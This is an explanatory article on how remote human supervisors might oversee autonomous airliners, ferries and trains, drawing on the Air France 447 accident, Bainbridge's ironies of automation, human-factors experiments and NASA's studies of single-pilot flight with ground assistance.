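# Remote human supervisors of autonomous airliners, ferries and trains

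## What a remote incident manager would do

A remote supervisor oversees one or more automated vehicles from another place, usually a control centre on the ground or ashore. This is already routine on some railways. Metro operators have run trains with no staff aboard since 1980, according to *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues. Shipping is at an earlier stage. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships in May 2026. The code is voluntary and applies to cargo ships, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026), so it does not cover passenger ferries. The IMO does not expect a binding version to take effect before 2032. Airliners still fly with at least two pilots in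 the cockpit.

The proposal is to take the crew off the vehicle and keep a few people in a control centre, who would leave normal running to the automation and act when it fails or signals for help. "Incident manager" is a description of this role, not an official job title. *Creating a New Role in Aviation*, by Wisk, an American company developing a four-passenger air taxi with no pilot aboard, uses "multi-vehicle supervisor". The British standards body, BSI, prefers "remote operator" in *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles*, as does the shipping press. For driverless cars the usual term is "remote assistant", as in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026). One reposted job advertisement, Virtual Vocations' *Remote Vehicle Assistance Agent* (2026), lists a high school diploma as required and experience of operating autonomous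 vehicles as preferred. Wisk has not settled whether its supervisors should be commercial pilots, air traffic controllers or both, and the American aviation regulator, the FAA, will have the final word.

### One imagined shift

A supervisor on a night shift might be responsible for four airliners over the Atlantic, none with a pilot aboard. (How many vehicles one person can handle, called the fan-out, is a separate research question.) For three hours the supervisor has nothing to do while the aircraft hold their heights, correct for the wind and report their positions. Then a smoke detector in the rear cargo hold of one aircraft sets off an alarm.

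The supervisor must first work out whether the alarm means a fire or a faulty sensor, partly by checking whether a second detector has tripped. The supervisor also needs to know whether the aircraft has already released its extinguishers, how much fuel it has, and which airports within reach are open and clear of fog. A pilot aboard might smell something or send a colleague aft to feel the floor, but the supervisor has only the sensor readings on the screen.

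The supervisor then chooses between the nearest runway and a longer one that is further away but has a better fire service. The supervisor sends the new destination to the aircraft, tells air traffic control, warns any cabin crew, and checks that the aircraft has turned. Before going back to the other three aircraft, the supervisor must also confirm that the automation has charge of the descent and landing and that no half-finished instruction is left in the system, a step that is easy to overlook. If all this takes a quarter of an hour, each of the other three aircraft will have flown more than 200 kilometres.

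Wisk's plans, as the company describes them, closely resemble this. The supervisor talks to air traffic control, can send an aircraft to another landing site and can order an immediate precautionary landing, but cannot fly the aircraft because the control station has no "stick and rudder pedals". The machine handles frequent and urgent tasks, such as keeping clear of other traffic and responding to system failures, and leaves the rarer, more complex ones to the person. Wisk also says it does not propose to replace the pilots of commercial airliners, so the imagined shift goes further than its plans.

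The maritime version of the job is more demanding. Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026) reports that, under the new code, the people responsible for an autonomous ship, aboard or ashore, should be able to interpret the system's output, verify the decisions it has initiated, and supervise and override the system. Someone who must verify decisions cannot just wait for an alarm, because a bad decision may not trigger one. The master also keeps overall responsibility for the ship, even when working from an office on land.

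### Who decides and who moves the vehicle

People use "remote control" loosely for at least three kinds of work. The most precise definitions are for road vehicles, in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that sets out the levels of driving automation.

| Form of work | Who decides | Who moves the vehicle | Example |
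|---|---|---|---|
| Remote supervision | The automation, unless the person steps in | The automation | A controller watches a metro line run to its timetable |
| Remote assistance | The person, on the point that has stopped the vehicle | The automation | An assistant looks through a car's cameras, sees that the object ahead is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed |
| Remote driving | The person, from moment to moment | The person, through a data link | An operator steers a car round an obstacle with a joystick |

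The same incident can call for either remote driving or remote assistance. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) gives the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle, which it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. A person in the operations centre may steer the car past by joystick, which is remote driving, or send an instruction that the car carries out by itself, which is remote assistance. A car that depends on the joystick is classified as Level 3, which means a person must stand ready to take over. If an instruction is enough, the car is Level 4, which means it can bring itself to a safe stop without anyone. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) reports that the committee that wrote the standard found this distinction one of its "thorniest issues".

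The British definition of remote assistance is narrower. BSI (2023) excludes driving, taking over after a failure, and any immediate safety-critical intervention. A remote assistant in this sense helps a journey continue and is never the last defence against a collision. The definition does not fit aircraft well. When Wisk's supervisor orders an immediate landing, the aircraft does all the flying, so the supervisor is not piloting it remotely, but the order may be as safety-critical as anything a pilot does.

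Different labels can also apply to different tasks on the same vehicle. The FAA prefers to describe specific tasks, rather than the whole aircraft, as automated. On that view, one person at one desk might supervise a ferry as it crosses the harbour and then drive it remotely as it docks. An incident manager would spend most of a shift supervising, some of it assisting and, where the design allows it, a few minutes driving. "Supervising" here has its everyday meaning; the SAE standard uses "supervise" only for a driver who watches over a simpler aid such as cruise control.

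### Attention and the data link

*Takeover* is the moment and the process by which a human assumes control from automation. A shore operator who takes the joystick when a ferry's automatic docking fails is taking over. The takeover is not complete until the operator knows which way the ferry is moving and the ferry responds to the joystick.

This knowledge is called *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. A metro controller needs to see that a train has stopped, understand that it is blocking a junction, and anticipate that the next train will have to wait in a tunnel in two minutes. Dave McKenney, a United Airlines captain who directed training programmes for a pilots' union, described the same need in automated cockpits. In remarks published by the Flight Safety Foundation, he said pilots must always know the aircraft's condition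 and understand the automation well enough to anticipate what it will do next.

A person is *out of the loop* when they have lost track of what a system is doing after a period of not controlling it. For example, a car passenger who has read a book for an hour and must suddenly take the wheel can see the road but does not know how fast the car is going, who is in the next lane or why the driver was braking. Regaining this knowledge takes time, and Hoem and colleagues ask designers of ships with limited autonomy to allow time for this before the operator has to act.

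*Vigilance decrement* is people's tendency to miss more rare signals the longer they watch for them. A guard watching quiet camera screens is more likely to miss an intruder late in a shift than in the first few minutes, and trying harder is not enough to prevent this.

An obvious remedy is to alert supervisors with an alarm instead of asking them to watch. The SAE standard calls readiness to respond to such a signal "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it. Relying on receptivity spares supervisors hours of uneventful watching, but they will be further out of the loop when the alarm sounds and will miss anything that does not trigger one. This leaves control-centre designers with an awkward trade-off, because the measures that keep people in the loop are largely the ones that tire them.

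Operating a vehicle from a distance adds *latency*, the delay between an event at the vehicle and the operator seeing it, or between a command and its effect. If the picture is delayed by half a second, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour is already about seven metres beyond where the remote driver sees it. That delay is serious for steering but hardly matters for choosing between two airports, which is a good reason for operators to send instructions rather than steer with a joystick.

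A *lost link* is a break in the data connection between the vehicle and the control centre, as when a car enters an underpass and the picture freezes. Even a skilled supervisor cannot help until the connection returns, so the vehicle has to follow a plan already stored on board. A remote supervisor can therefore never be the only safeguard against a failure that might happen during a lost link.

### How each vehicle reaches a safe state

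What such a plan can achieve depends on the vehicle. The *minimum-risk condition* is the safest state a vehicle can reach by itself when it cannot continue, such as a car stopped on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. SAE International's version for road vehicles is "a stable, stopped condition", but the automation may either pull out of traffic or stop in a live lane. The maritime code, printed in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), has a section headed "Fallback state", a broader term that need not mean stopping.

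Suppose the smoke alarm from the imagined shift sounds on a train, a ferry and an airliner.

A train can brake to a stop at almost any moment, and at metro speeds this takes well under a minute. Rails hold it in place, and train brakes commonly apply automatically if they lose power or air pressure. Once the train has stopped, the supervisor has time to think, provided the signalling keeps other trains away. Stopping immediately is not always the best choice, since a train with smoke on board is better at a platform than in a tunnel.

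A ferry can also stop moving through the water, but it then drifts. A current of one knot carries it about thirty metres a minute, which matters much more in a narrow harbour or beside a busy shipping lane than in open water. To hold its position, the ferry needs an anchor, a tug or working thrusters, and the thrusters may be what has failed. How much time the supervisor has depends on the wind, the current and what the ferry could drift into.

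An airliner cannot stop mid-journey as a train can, because its wings need forward speed to hold it up. The nearest runway where it can land safely may be an hour or more away. To get there, a person or an automated system has to navigate, manage the fuel, descend, line up and land, with the original fault still present and perhaps getting worse. If every engine fails, the aircraft can still glide, but only for a limited time.

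A train's automation can have a very simple last resort, and a supervisor who responds late may cause little more than a delay. An uncrewed airliner needs automation that can complete an emergency landing with a damaged aircraft and no data link. Without such automation, it depends on a remote person taking over in time. A ferry falls between these cases, and is closer to the train on a calm day in open water.

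### Why companies want the role, and why others doubt it

The most obvious motive for remote supervision is to save money. Airlines pay at least two pilots on every flight and more on long ones, and aviation planners have warned for years of a pilot shortage. For metros without staff aboard, Hoem and colleagues list lower operating costs among the claimed advantages, along with reliability, capacity and energy efficiency. The saving is smaller but more immediate with driverless cars. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* points out that a remote assistant saves the fleet operator from sending someone to free a stuck car.

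The other argument is that human error plays a part in many accidents, so having fewer humans at the controls should make transport safer. Hoem and colleagues report this argument but are not persuaded by it. Automation may bring new kinds of accident, including ones that the person in control used to prevent, and accident statistics seldom record the accidents that people prevented. They also note that there is not yet the statistical evidence to estimate how often autonomous transport systems will have accidents.

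The first doubt about the role is whether supervisors can respond well to rare, sudden problems in a vehicle they were not controlling. Pilots already face a milder form of this problem, best known from the loss of Air France 447. Vertical's *Stick and rudder not required* explains that regulators have generally certified today's aircraft automation on the assumption that a pilot can take over when it fails. That pilot must understand the failure at once. Najmedin Meshkati, who has taught human factors to pilots for 25 years, warns in USC Viterbi School of Engineering's *When Robots Take the Wheel* (2018) that the person who has to grab the controls may not be prepared. A remote supervisor has less information to work with than someone inside the vehicle.

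Remote supervisors may also lose their skills. Amy Pritchett, speaking at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, wondered whether someone who does little of the driving could still perform an emergency manoeuvre. Her larger complaint was that specialists in her field tend to accept the division of work between person and machine and then argue about screens, training and procedures. Hoem and colleagues found much the same in the projects they reviewed, where developers automated as much as they could and assumed people could monitor the rest.

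Supporters of the role can reply that an incident manager is not a standby pilot. Wisk's supervisor is never supposed to rescue an aircraft by flying it manually, and choosing a landing site from a desk does not require a pilot's reflexes. This answers Pritchett's worry about skill only if the automation can handle every failure that a person could not respond to in time. The robotics researcher Missy Cummings doubts that current systems are that dependable. In a talk published by the National Academies, she described how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign can make a computer-vision system read it as a speed limit sign, and she called such capabilities too "brittle" for systems that must be certifiably safe for humans.

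## Air France 447: taking over from an autopilot

Airline pilots steer by hand for only two to seven minutes of an average flight, Amy Pritchett said in a talk at the Volpe Center. For the rest of the flight they look out of the window, talk to air traffic control and their airline's staff, and stay ready to take the controls. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), a DOT Office of Inspector General audit of pilot training, cites the FAA's estimate that automation is in use for 90 per cent of flying time. The two figures agree only roughly, since a tenth of a three-hour flight is eighteen minutes, and neither source explains how its figure was calculated. By either figure, airline pilots already spend most of the flight supervising.

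Much of this supervision prepares for trouble that may never come. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, gives examples from interviews with airline pilots. One pilot habitually listened to the cabin crew's calls to each other, and so learned that a passenger was ill while the problem was still developing. Another checked the fuel more carefully before flying to Miami in August, because thunderstorms there can delay arrivals.

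Airlines train pilots less carefully to monitor than to fly. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans examined by the DOT Office of Inspector General specifically mentioned monitoring, and FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess it except by listening to pilots' callouts. A 1994 American review found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The review included only accidents in which the crew had played a part, so the figure shows how common monitoring errors are in such accidents, not how often crews fail.

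### From disconnection to impact

Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. The fullest account of what followed is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, which had both flight recorders.

At about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain went to rest, as crews on long flights do. He left two co-pilots in charge as the aircraft approached a band of tropical storms at 35,000 feet. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat, who had 2,936 hours of experience, was flying, and the captain had implicitly made him the relief captain. The co-pilot on the left had 6,547 hours. At about 2:08 they turned 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid something on the weather radar, and slowed slightly for the turbulence.

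An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. At 2:10:05, after ice crystals had probably blocked the probes, the speed readings no longer matched. The autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm, followed by the automatic engine control. The flight controls switched to a back-up mode without the protections that normally keep an A330 from stalling. The pilot on the right said, "I have the controls."

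The aircraft had begun to roll, reaching 8.4 degrees within two seconds. The pilot on the right responded with large side-to-side movements of the stick and pulled it back, which raised the nose to 11 degrees in ten seconds. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The pilot on the left noticed that they had "lost the speeds", read out messages from the central warning screen in no clear order, and told his colleague several times to go down. The nose came down a little, but the aircraft kept climbing.

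At 2:10:51 the stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Student pilots learn in their first hours to recover by lowering the nose. The pilot on the right selected full power and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall. At 2:11:37 the pilot on the left took the controls, and his colleague took them back almost immediately without saying anything.

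The captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42, 97 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected. The altimeter showed roughly the same altitude as when he had left, but the aircraft was now falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection, and everyone aboard died.

### What the crew saw and what was true

Apart from the speed readings, very little was wrong with the aircraft. The engines and control surfaces responded normally throughout. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for 29 seconds, and the right-hand display for at most 61 seconds. The prescribed response was to turn off the remaining automatic guidance and hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings came back. According to the BEA's reconstruction, what the crew could see and hear stopped matching this situation within seconds.

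| Time | What reached the crew | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot alarm sounds, and the speed on the left display falls from about 275 knots to 60 | The aircraft is still close to its normal speed and height |
| 2:10:10 | A stall warning sounds briefly | The warning is genuine, because the pull on the stick has steepened the angle at which the wings meet the air |
| 2:10:05 to 2:10:50 | Messages list the systems that have disconnected and give a maximum speed, but none mentions the speed sensors | The aircraft is climbing and slowing down |
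| 2:10:51 | The stall warning becomes continuous, the airframe starts to shake, and guidance bars on the display indicate a slight climb | The aircraft is about to stall, and only lowering the nose will help |
| 2:11:42 | The stall warning stops as the captain comes in | The stall has become so deep that the computers treat the airflow readings as invalid, which silences the warning |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot on the right lowers the nose, and the warning starts again | The angle has eased slightly and the readings have become valid again |

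The last two rows show how the A330's stall warning could mislead a pilot. Below a measured speed of 60 knots, the system discarded the measurement it depended on, and the warning stopped. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling back cured the problem and pushing forward caused it. The BEA thought that by then only an exceptionally purposeful crew with a good understanding of the situation might have recovered.

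The guidance bars did harm earlier, when the stall warning sounded and they were indicating a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. They had vanished when the speed readings failed, then come back on their own, which made them look trustworthy. The pilot on the right may also have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. The warning screen displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, he had learned in training to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall, and he later said he had the impression they "have speed". An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the continuous stall warning, and may have drowned out many other sounds.

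The BEA considered the pilot's first pull on the stick a fairly understandable startled reaction. It could not determine why he kept pulling, but offered several possible explanations, including that he was acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud. It did not treat the crew as unusually poor. In earlier cases of lost airspeed readings, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant, and apparently none had carried out the emergency manoeuvre.

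### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had described much of this a quarter of a century earlier, mainly in chemical and similar industrial plants, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge starts with a designer who considers people unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These usually include the hardest ones, checking that the automation works and taking over when it does not.

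Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the automation fails. Novices over-correct and make the process oscillate, and they cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from the fault or from their own mistakes. Operators take over mainly when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine manual control.

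Knowledge fades in a similar way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would lack.

Operators also need situation awareness, which Bainbridge described as a running picture of the process made up of predictions and decisions. She noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must act at once has very little information to act on.

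The remaining task, monitoring, is subject to the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention over time. Citing Norman Mackworth's experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can stay vigilant for only about half an hour, and she asked who would notice if an alarm system used in their place failed. A person also cannot check a computer's decisions as it makes them if engineers installed it because it decides faster and uses more information than a person can. Her final irony is that operators of the most successful systems get the least practice and need the most expensive training, because those systems so rarely fail.

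Flight 447 supports parts of this. The pilot's first stick movements made the aircraft roll from side to side, partly because he was adapting to a control mode he rarely encountered. The captain returned to the cockpit without knowing what had been happening and never came to understand the situation. The crew had been trained to follow instructions, but they needed to diagnose the problem.

Other parts fit less well. Vigilance had little to do with the accident, since the crew were already busy with the weather, the alarm was unmistakable, and they responded at once. According to the BEA, the co-pilots had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, and their stall exercises had taken place at around 10,000 feet, with the stall announced in advance. This is closer to Bainbridge's warning that later generations of operators would lack manual skills than to her point that experienced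 operators lose them through disuse.

Bainbridge proposed that automation should stop a process when stopping it is simple and cheap. Some processes must be stabilised instead, and her example is an aircraft in the air. For failures that unfold over more than a few seconds, she proposed that operators gain time with responses they have practised until they are automatic. Holding a known nose angle and power setting is one such response. Where a failure is too fast for people and no reliable automatic response exists, she thought that nobody should build the system if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

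### Evidence from experiments

Her argument rested on scattered evidence, and psychologists have since tested several parts of it. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people choose routes for a car with the help of an expert system, whose role ranged over five levels from none to full control. The system then failed. People who had left the decisions to full automation took longer to decide after the failure than those who had been deciding for themselves. They had noticed the basic facts about as well as the others but understood them less. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to a shift from active to passive processing. Choosing routes is less demanding than flying, so the study is better evidence for this mechanism than for the size of its effect in a cockpit.

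The evidence on skill loss among airline pilots is mixed. The DOT Office of Inspector General cites a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study that scored pilots' manual flying on a five-point scale, where 4 meets the FAA's standard. Average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, which the study attributed partly to declining skill. But the pilots were scored only once and might have done no better years before, so the scores cannot show a decline.

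In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and handling of the controls were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a moving map, working out the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation flew tended to do worse.

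This finding is the more troubling of the two for remote supervision. A supervisor with no stick, like the one in Wisk's plans, does not need the skill that lasted. The job would mainly be recognising failures and working out what comes next.

Surprise weakens performance further. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams presented 18 airline pilots with stalls, wind shear (a sudden change in the wind) and engine failures on take-off. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when these events came as they do in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied much more when the same events came unexpectedly. The BEA had likewise complained that pilots in simulators more or less know which failure is coming, and therefore never learn how shock affects them or their teamwork.

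In the broadest test, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. These harms were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. An incident manager would supervise automation well past that point, since it chooses and carries out nearly every action.

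Some researchers doubt that this pattern holds outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off. Wickens and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested what happens when the automation fails. This is a serious objection, because the theory predicts that the damage occurs during such failures. Still, it is unclear how far results from volunteers doing simple tasks apply to trained professionals, who know their systems well and work in teams.

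### What crews put right

Accident records leave out the accidents that pilots prevent. At an industry conference in 2026, Pritchett said that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights and that pilots typically handle them as part of routine work, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). In just over half of accidents, she said, something technical fails and the pilots cannot resolve it. She considers the proportion of accidents involving pilots meaningless, because pilots are aboard for all of them.

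The figure of one flight in five does not show how many of those flights would have ended badly without a pilot. Some malfunctions are presumably trivial, and better automation could handle others. Larger studies provide similar evidence but do not settle the question. The PARC/CAST working group, a joint effort by the FAA and the aviation industry, studied 734 incident reports, 26 accidents and observers' records of 9,155 ordinary flights. *Automation Vulnerabilities* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports the group's finding that pilots of highly automated jets routinely handle difficult flight-path tasks, although the most demanding situations still add considerably to their workload. The group also identified weaknesses in manual flying and over-reliance on automation.

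United Airlines flight 232 is an extreme example of what a crew can do. On 19 July 1989 the DC-10's tail engine burst in cruise, and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems that moved the flight controls. The manufacturer, the airline and the FAA had considered this so unlikely that there was no procedure for it. The crew, joined by a United training and checking pilot who was aboard as a passenger, found that they could steer roughly by giving one of the remaining engines more power than the other. They reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but a wing dropped just before touchdown and the aircraft rolled over and burned. Of the 296 people aboard, 185 survived.

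Sarter and colleagues recount that DC-10 pilots who later tried the same approach in a simulator could not control the aircraft with any precision, and that the American accident investigators concluded no one could train for it. The United crew had about 45 minutes to learn how the damaged aircraft responded, while the crew of Flight 447 had 46 seconds before the stall warning became continuous. The United crew also knew early on that they had lost their controls, but the Flight 447 crew never worked out what had failed.

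Sarter and colleagues analysed fourteen such accidents and concluded that some failures, including hidden software faults and floods of simultaneous alarms, will require pilots for the foreseeable future. They chose accidents in which the crew averted something worse, so the sample shows that rescues happen but not how often. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further, calling variation in how people work an indispensable asset without which procedures, training and automation would hardly ever succeed. Engineers tend to regard that variation as a defect to remove. Flight 447 fits the paper's view poorly, because the crew departed from a procedure that would have saved them.

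### What a person on the ground would lack

A remote supervisor would not feel the aircraft shake, hear ice striking the windscreen or smell ozone from the storm. The crew of Flight 447 had all of these cues and gained little from them. The shaking may have suggested excessive speed, and other crews had mistaken the sound of ice crystals for rain. The United crew, however, learned to steer their aircraft partly by feeling it move. Distance might even help a remote supervisor, who would work in a quiet room without cockpit alarms and would probably be less shocked. The supervisor could also have a direct display of the wing's angle to the air, which the A330's pilots did not have.

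The loss of a colleague in the next seat would be harder to compensate for. Pilots who sit together can see what the other is doing without asking, but the A330's sidesticks move independently, so the pilot on the left could not easily see that his colleague was pulling back. Four people worked on the problem on the United flight, though, and a control centre could bring in any number of experts if they could join quickly enough.

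Remote supervisors would also depend on the data link. Flight 447's crew last spoke to controllers at 1:35. Their attempts to set up automatic position reporting with Dakar failed because of a formatting error in a flight plan. The aircraft sent fault messages to the airline, but no control centre issued an emergency alert until 8:22, about six hours after the crash. The BEA found that a working connection would probably have alerted the controller to the loss of height. A supervisor would need far more than such an alert to intervene within a minute over an ocean in a storm.

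Pritchett asks that automation recognise when it is reaching its limits, signal that it needs help and explain the problem in terms a busy person can grasp. Flight 447's autopilot did in effect signal that it needed help. The A330's computers had also detected that the speed readings disagreed and changed the control mode as a result, but the screen listed only the consequences. Pritchett raises a further, legal difficulty in Aerospace America. Under American rules, the pilot in command, even a remote one, can delegate authority to a machine but stays responsible for the outcome.

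The captain's position in the accident was the closest to an incident manager's. He was fully qualified, had been away from the controls, and arrived after the trouble had started, two minutes and 46 seconds before the crash. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". To understand more, he would have had to question them about the past minute and a half, and there was no time. If there were no pilots aboard, a supervisor would have to get that history from the aircraft's displays.

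## NASA's experiments with a co-pilot on the ground

In 2012 NASA began to study whether an airliner could fly safely with one pilot aboard and help from the ground. This is a smaller step than removing both pilots, but it depends on someone on the ground being able to join a flight already in trouble, as Flight 447's captain did, and quickly help.

### One pilot aboard and help on call

Airliners of the 1950s typically had five people in the cockpit. Better radios, navigation equipment and engines removed the need for a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer, and the captain and first officer (the co-pilot) took over the remaining work. In *Concept of Operations for RCO/SPO*, Matessa, Strybel and colleagues describe single-pilot flying as a harder next step, because new cockpit equipment alone may not make it safe. A lone pilot will sometimes need another person's help with a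 complex problem, and someone or something has to land the aircraft if the pilot collapses.

In NASA's concept, the captain stays in command and cockpit automation does more of the routine work. A ground operator in the airline's operations centre watches several flights. If one gets into trouble, the operator gives it full attention and becomes its co-pilot, which NASA calls "dedicated assistance". The operator can change the route in the aircraft's flight computer and send a new speed, height or heading to the autopilot, but cannot fly the aircraft by hand.

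The operator has to watch several flights because otherwise the airline saves nothing. Matessa and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 people, nearly all of them pilots, to operate 100 airliners in the air today. An airline that swapped each co-pilot for a ground operator would employ just as many people and would also have to pay for ground stations and data links. Replacing every co-pilot with automation alone might cost as much as it saved. NASA looked for an option between these two, with fewer people and moderately better automation. However, an operator who divides their attention among many flights may know little about a flight when its pilot calls for help.

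### Three versions of the ground job

NASA started from the existing job of airline dispatcher. Dispatchers at US airlines plan flights and follow their progress, each handling about twenty at a time. They share legal responsibility for each flight with its captain and must know as much about aviation as an airline pilot, but they do not have to be able to fly.

A *hybrid* operator would be both dispatcher and pilot. In quiet periods the hybrid would plan and follow flights, read out checklists or work out how much fuel a delay would use. When one flight needed full attention, the hybrid would brief colleagues on the other flights, hand those flights over and stay with that one. The hybrid would already know the weather and the flight's history, and would mainly have to find out what had just changed.

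A *specialist* would be a pilot on standby. Dispatchers would follow the flights and call the specialist in an emergency, so the specialist would start with only the dispatcher's briefing and the aircraft's displays. Matessa and colleagues suggest that pilots could rotate through this job, flying for several weeks, then spending a week on the ground. That would help preserve the skills that Bainbridge expected to fade.

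The third version is named after the harbour pilots who guide ships into port. This operator would know one busy area, such as the airspace around New York, and join each flight as it arrived or left. In NASA's example, the harbour pilot studies the aircraft's displays and calls the captain about 185 kilometres before the descent into Chicago begins. The captain explains the plan and divides the work. Usually the harbour pilot handles the radio and the flight computer while the captain controls the aircraft. This version avoids most of the difficulty of the other two because both people know in advance when the call will come.

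Hybrid operators would cost more to train because they would have to learn two professions. NASA could test whether their familiarity with a flight was worth the extra money.

### Pilots in separate rooms

Joel Lachter and colleagues (2014) first examined the effect of seating a crew's two pilots apart. Ten crews flew difficult simulated flights that required a diversion (a landing somewhere other than the planned destination). They flew some side by side and others in separate rooms with an open microphone between them. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues report in *Human-Automation Teaming* that pilots were less sure when separated which of them was flying, whether the other was entering a new altitude, and whether a task was finished.

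In *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*, Johnson reports that separated crews had many more moments of confusion, but found no evidence that separation affected flight performance. Most pilots preferred to sit together and gave the separated flights lower ratings for safety, communication and coordination.

The researchers then built tools to replace what the pilots could no longer see. A touch panel at each station showed who was responsible for the radio, the flight computer and the autopilot settings. The pilots also had a video link and charts that both could mark. In a second experiment, 18 crews flew even busier flights, either together in a full-motion simulator or apart, with the captain in the cockpit and the co-pilot at a ground station. Separated crews with the tools exchanged more information relevant to their decisions and acknowledged each other more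 often than separated crews without them. This does not prove that they made better decisions, but missing acknowledgements had been a problem in the first experiment. All the flights ended successfully. The pilots again preferred sitting together, though they agreed that working apart seemed feasible.

In the same experiment, the co-pilots on the ground also had a simple dispatcher's task, routing other aircraft around storms. They stopped doing it when the captain asked for help. Battiste and colleagues concluded that an operator helping one flight should have no others to look after. Therefore, whenever an operator had to handle an emergency, colleagues would have to take over that person's other flights.

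### Joining a flight already in trouble

The next experiment was the most direct test of an incident manager's job. In *Pilot situation awareness and its implications for single pilot operations* (2015), Brandt, Lachter and colleagues put 35 commercial pilots at a ground station, trained them for about three and a half hours and gave each of them six emergencies lasting 15 to 30 minutes. The flights were over the Rocky Mountains, where bad weather can close several airports at once and leave no other major one nearby. One aircraft lost a hydraulic pump, another had a critically ill passenger, and all of them had to divert.

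The researchers varied how much the pilots could learn about the flight beforehand. In two of the six runs, the pilot worked as a specialist and joined with no prior knowledge of the flight, after a message as short as "Sir, flight 123 needs dedicated assistance." In two others, the pilot had been following ten flights, including the one that later needed help, but had not spoken to its captain. In the remaining two, the pilot had already handled a minor request from the same aircraft.

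During each run, a question about the flight or the pilot's workload appeared on a screen every two to four minutes. Pilots' earlier knowledge of the flight made no detectable difference to the share of questions they answered correctly, the share they missed, or their workload while helping. Unexpectedly, pilots who joined with no earlier knowledge of the flight answered faster, in 5.0 seconds on average, than those who had followed it without speaking to it, who took 6.7 seconds. Those who had dealt with the flight before took 5.4 seconds, which did not differ reliably from either. After the runs, pilots' ratings of their workload while preparing to help varied significantly with what they had known, but their ratings of flight safety, their own effectiveness and the difficulty of gathering information did not.

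Brandt and colleagues concluded that starting without situation awareness is not an issue if the ground station displays the right information. They plausibly explained that once an engine fails, the arrival time at the original destination no longer matters and the operator needs the engine checklist and the weather at nearby airports, so much of what a hybrid operator has learned by then is out of date. The station also had a landing planner that searched for runways within 150 miles, worked out paths around storms and high ground, and ranked them by risk. Almost all the pilots liked it, though most wanted to see more of the reasons for its choices.

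The conditions favored the newcomers, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the research on people who are out of the loop. A healthy captain was aboard who knew what had happened and could explain it. The specialists' runs began with the call for help, so the specialists were fresh rather than several hours into a quiet shift. In the other runs, the fourth aircraft to call was always the one in trouble, a pattern the pilots may well have noticed. The problems also allowed time for discussion, which Flight 447's crew did not have.

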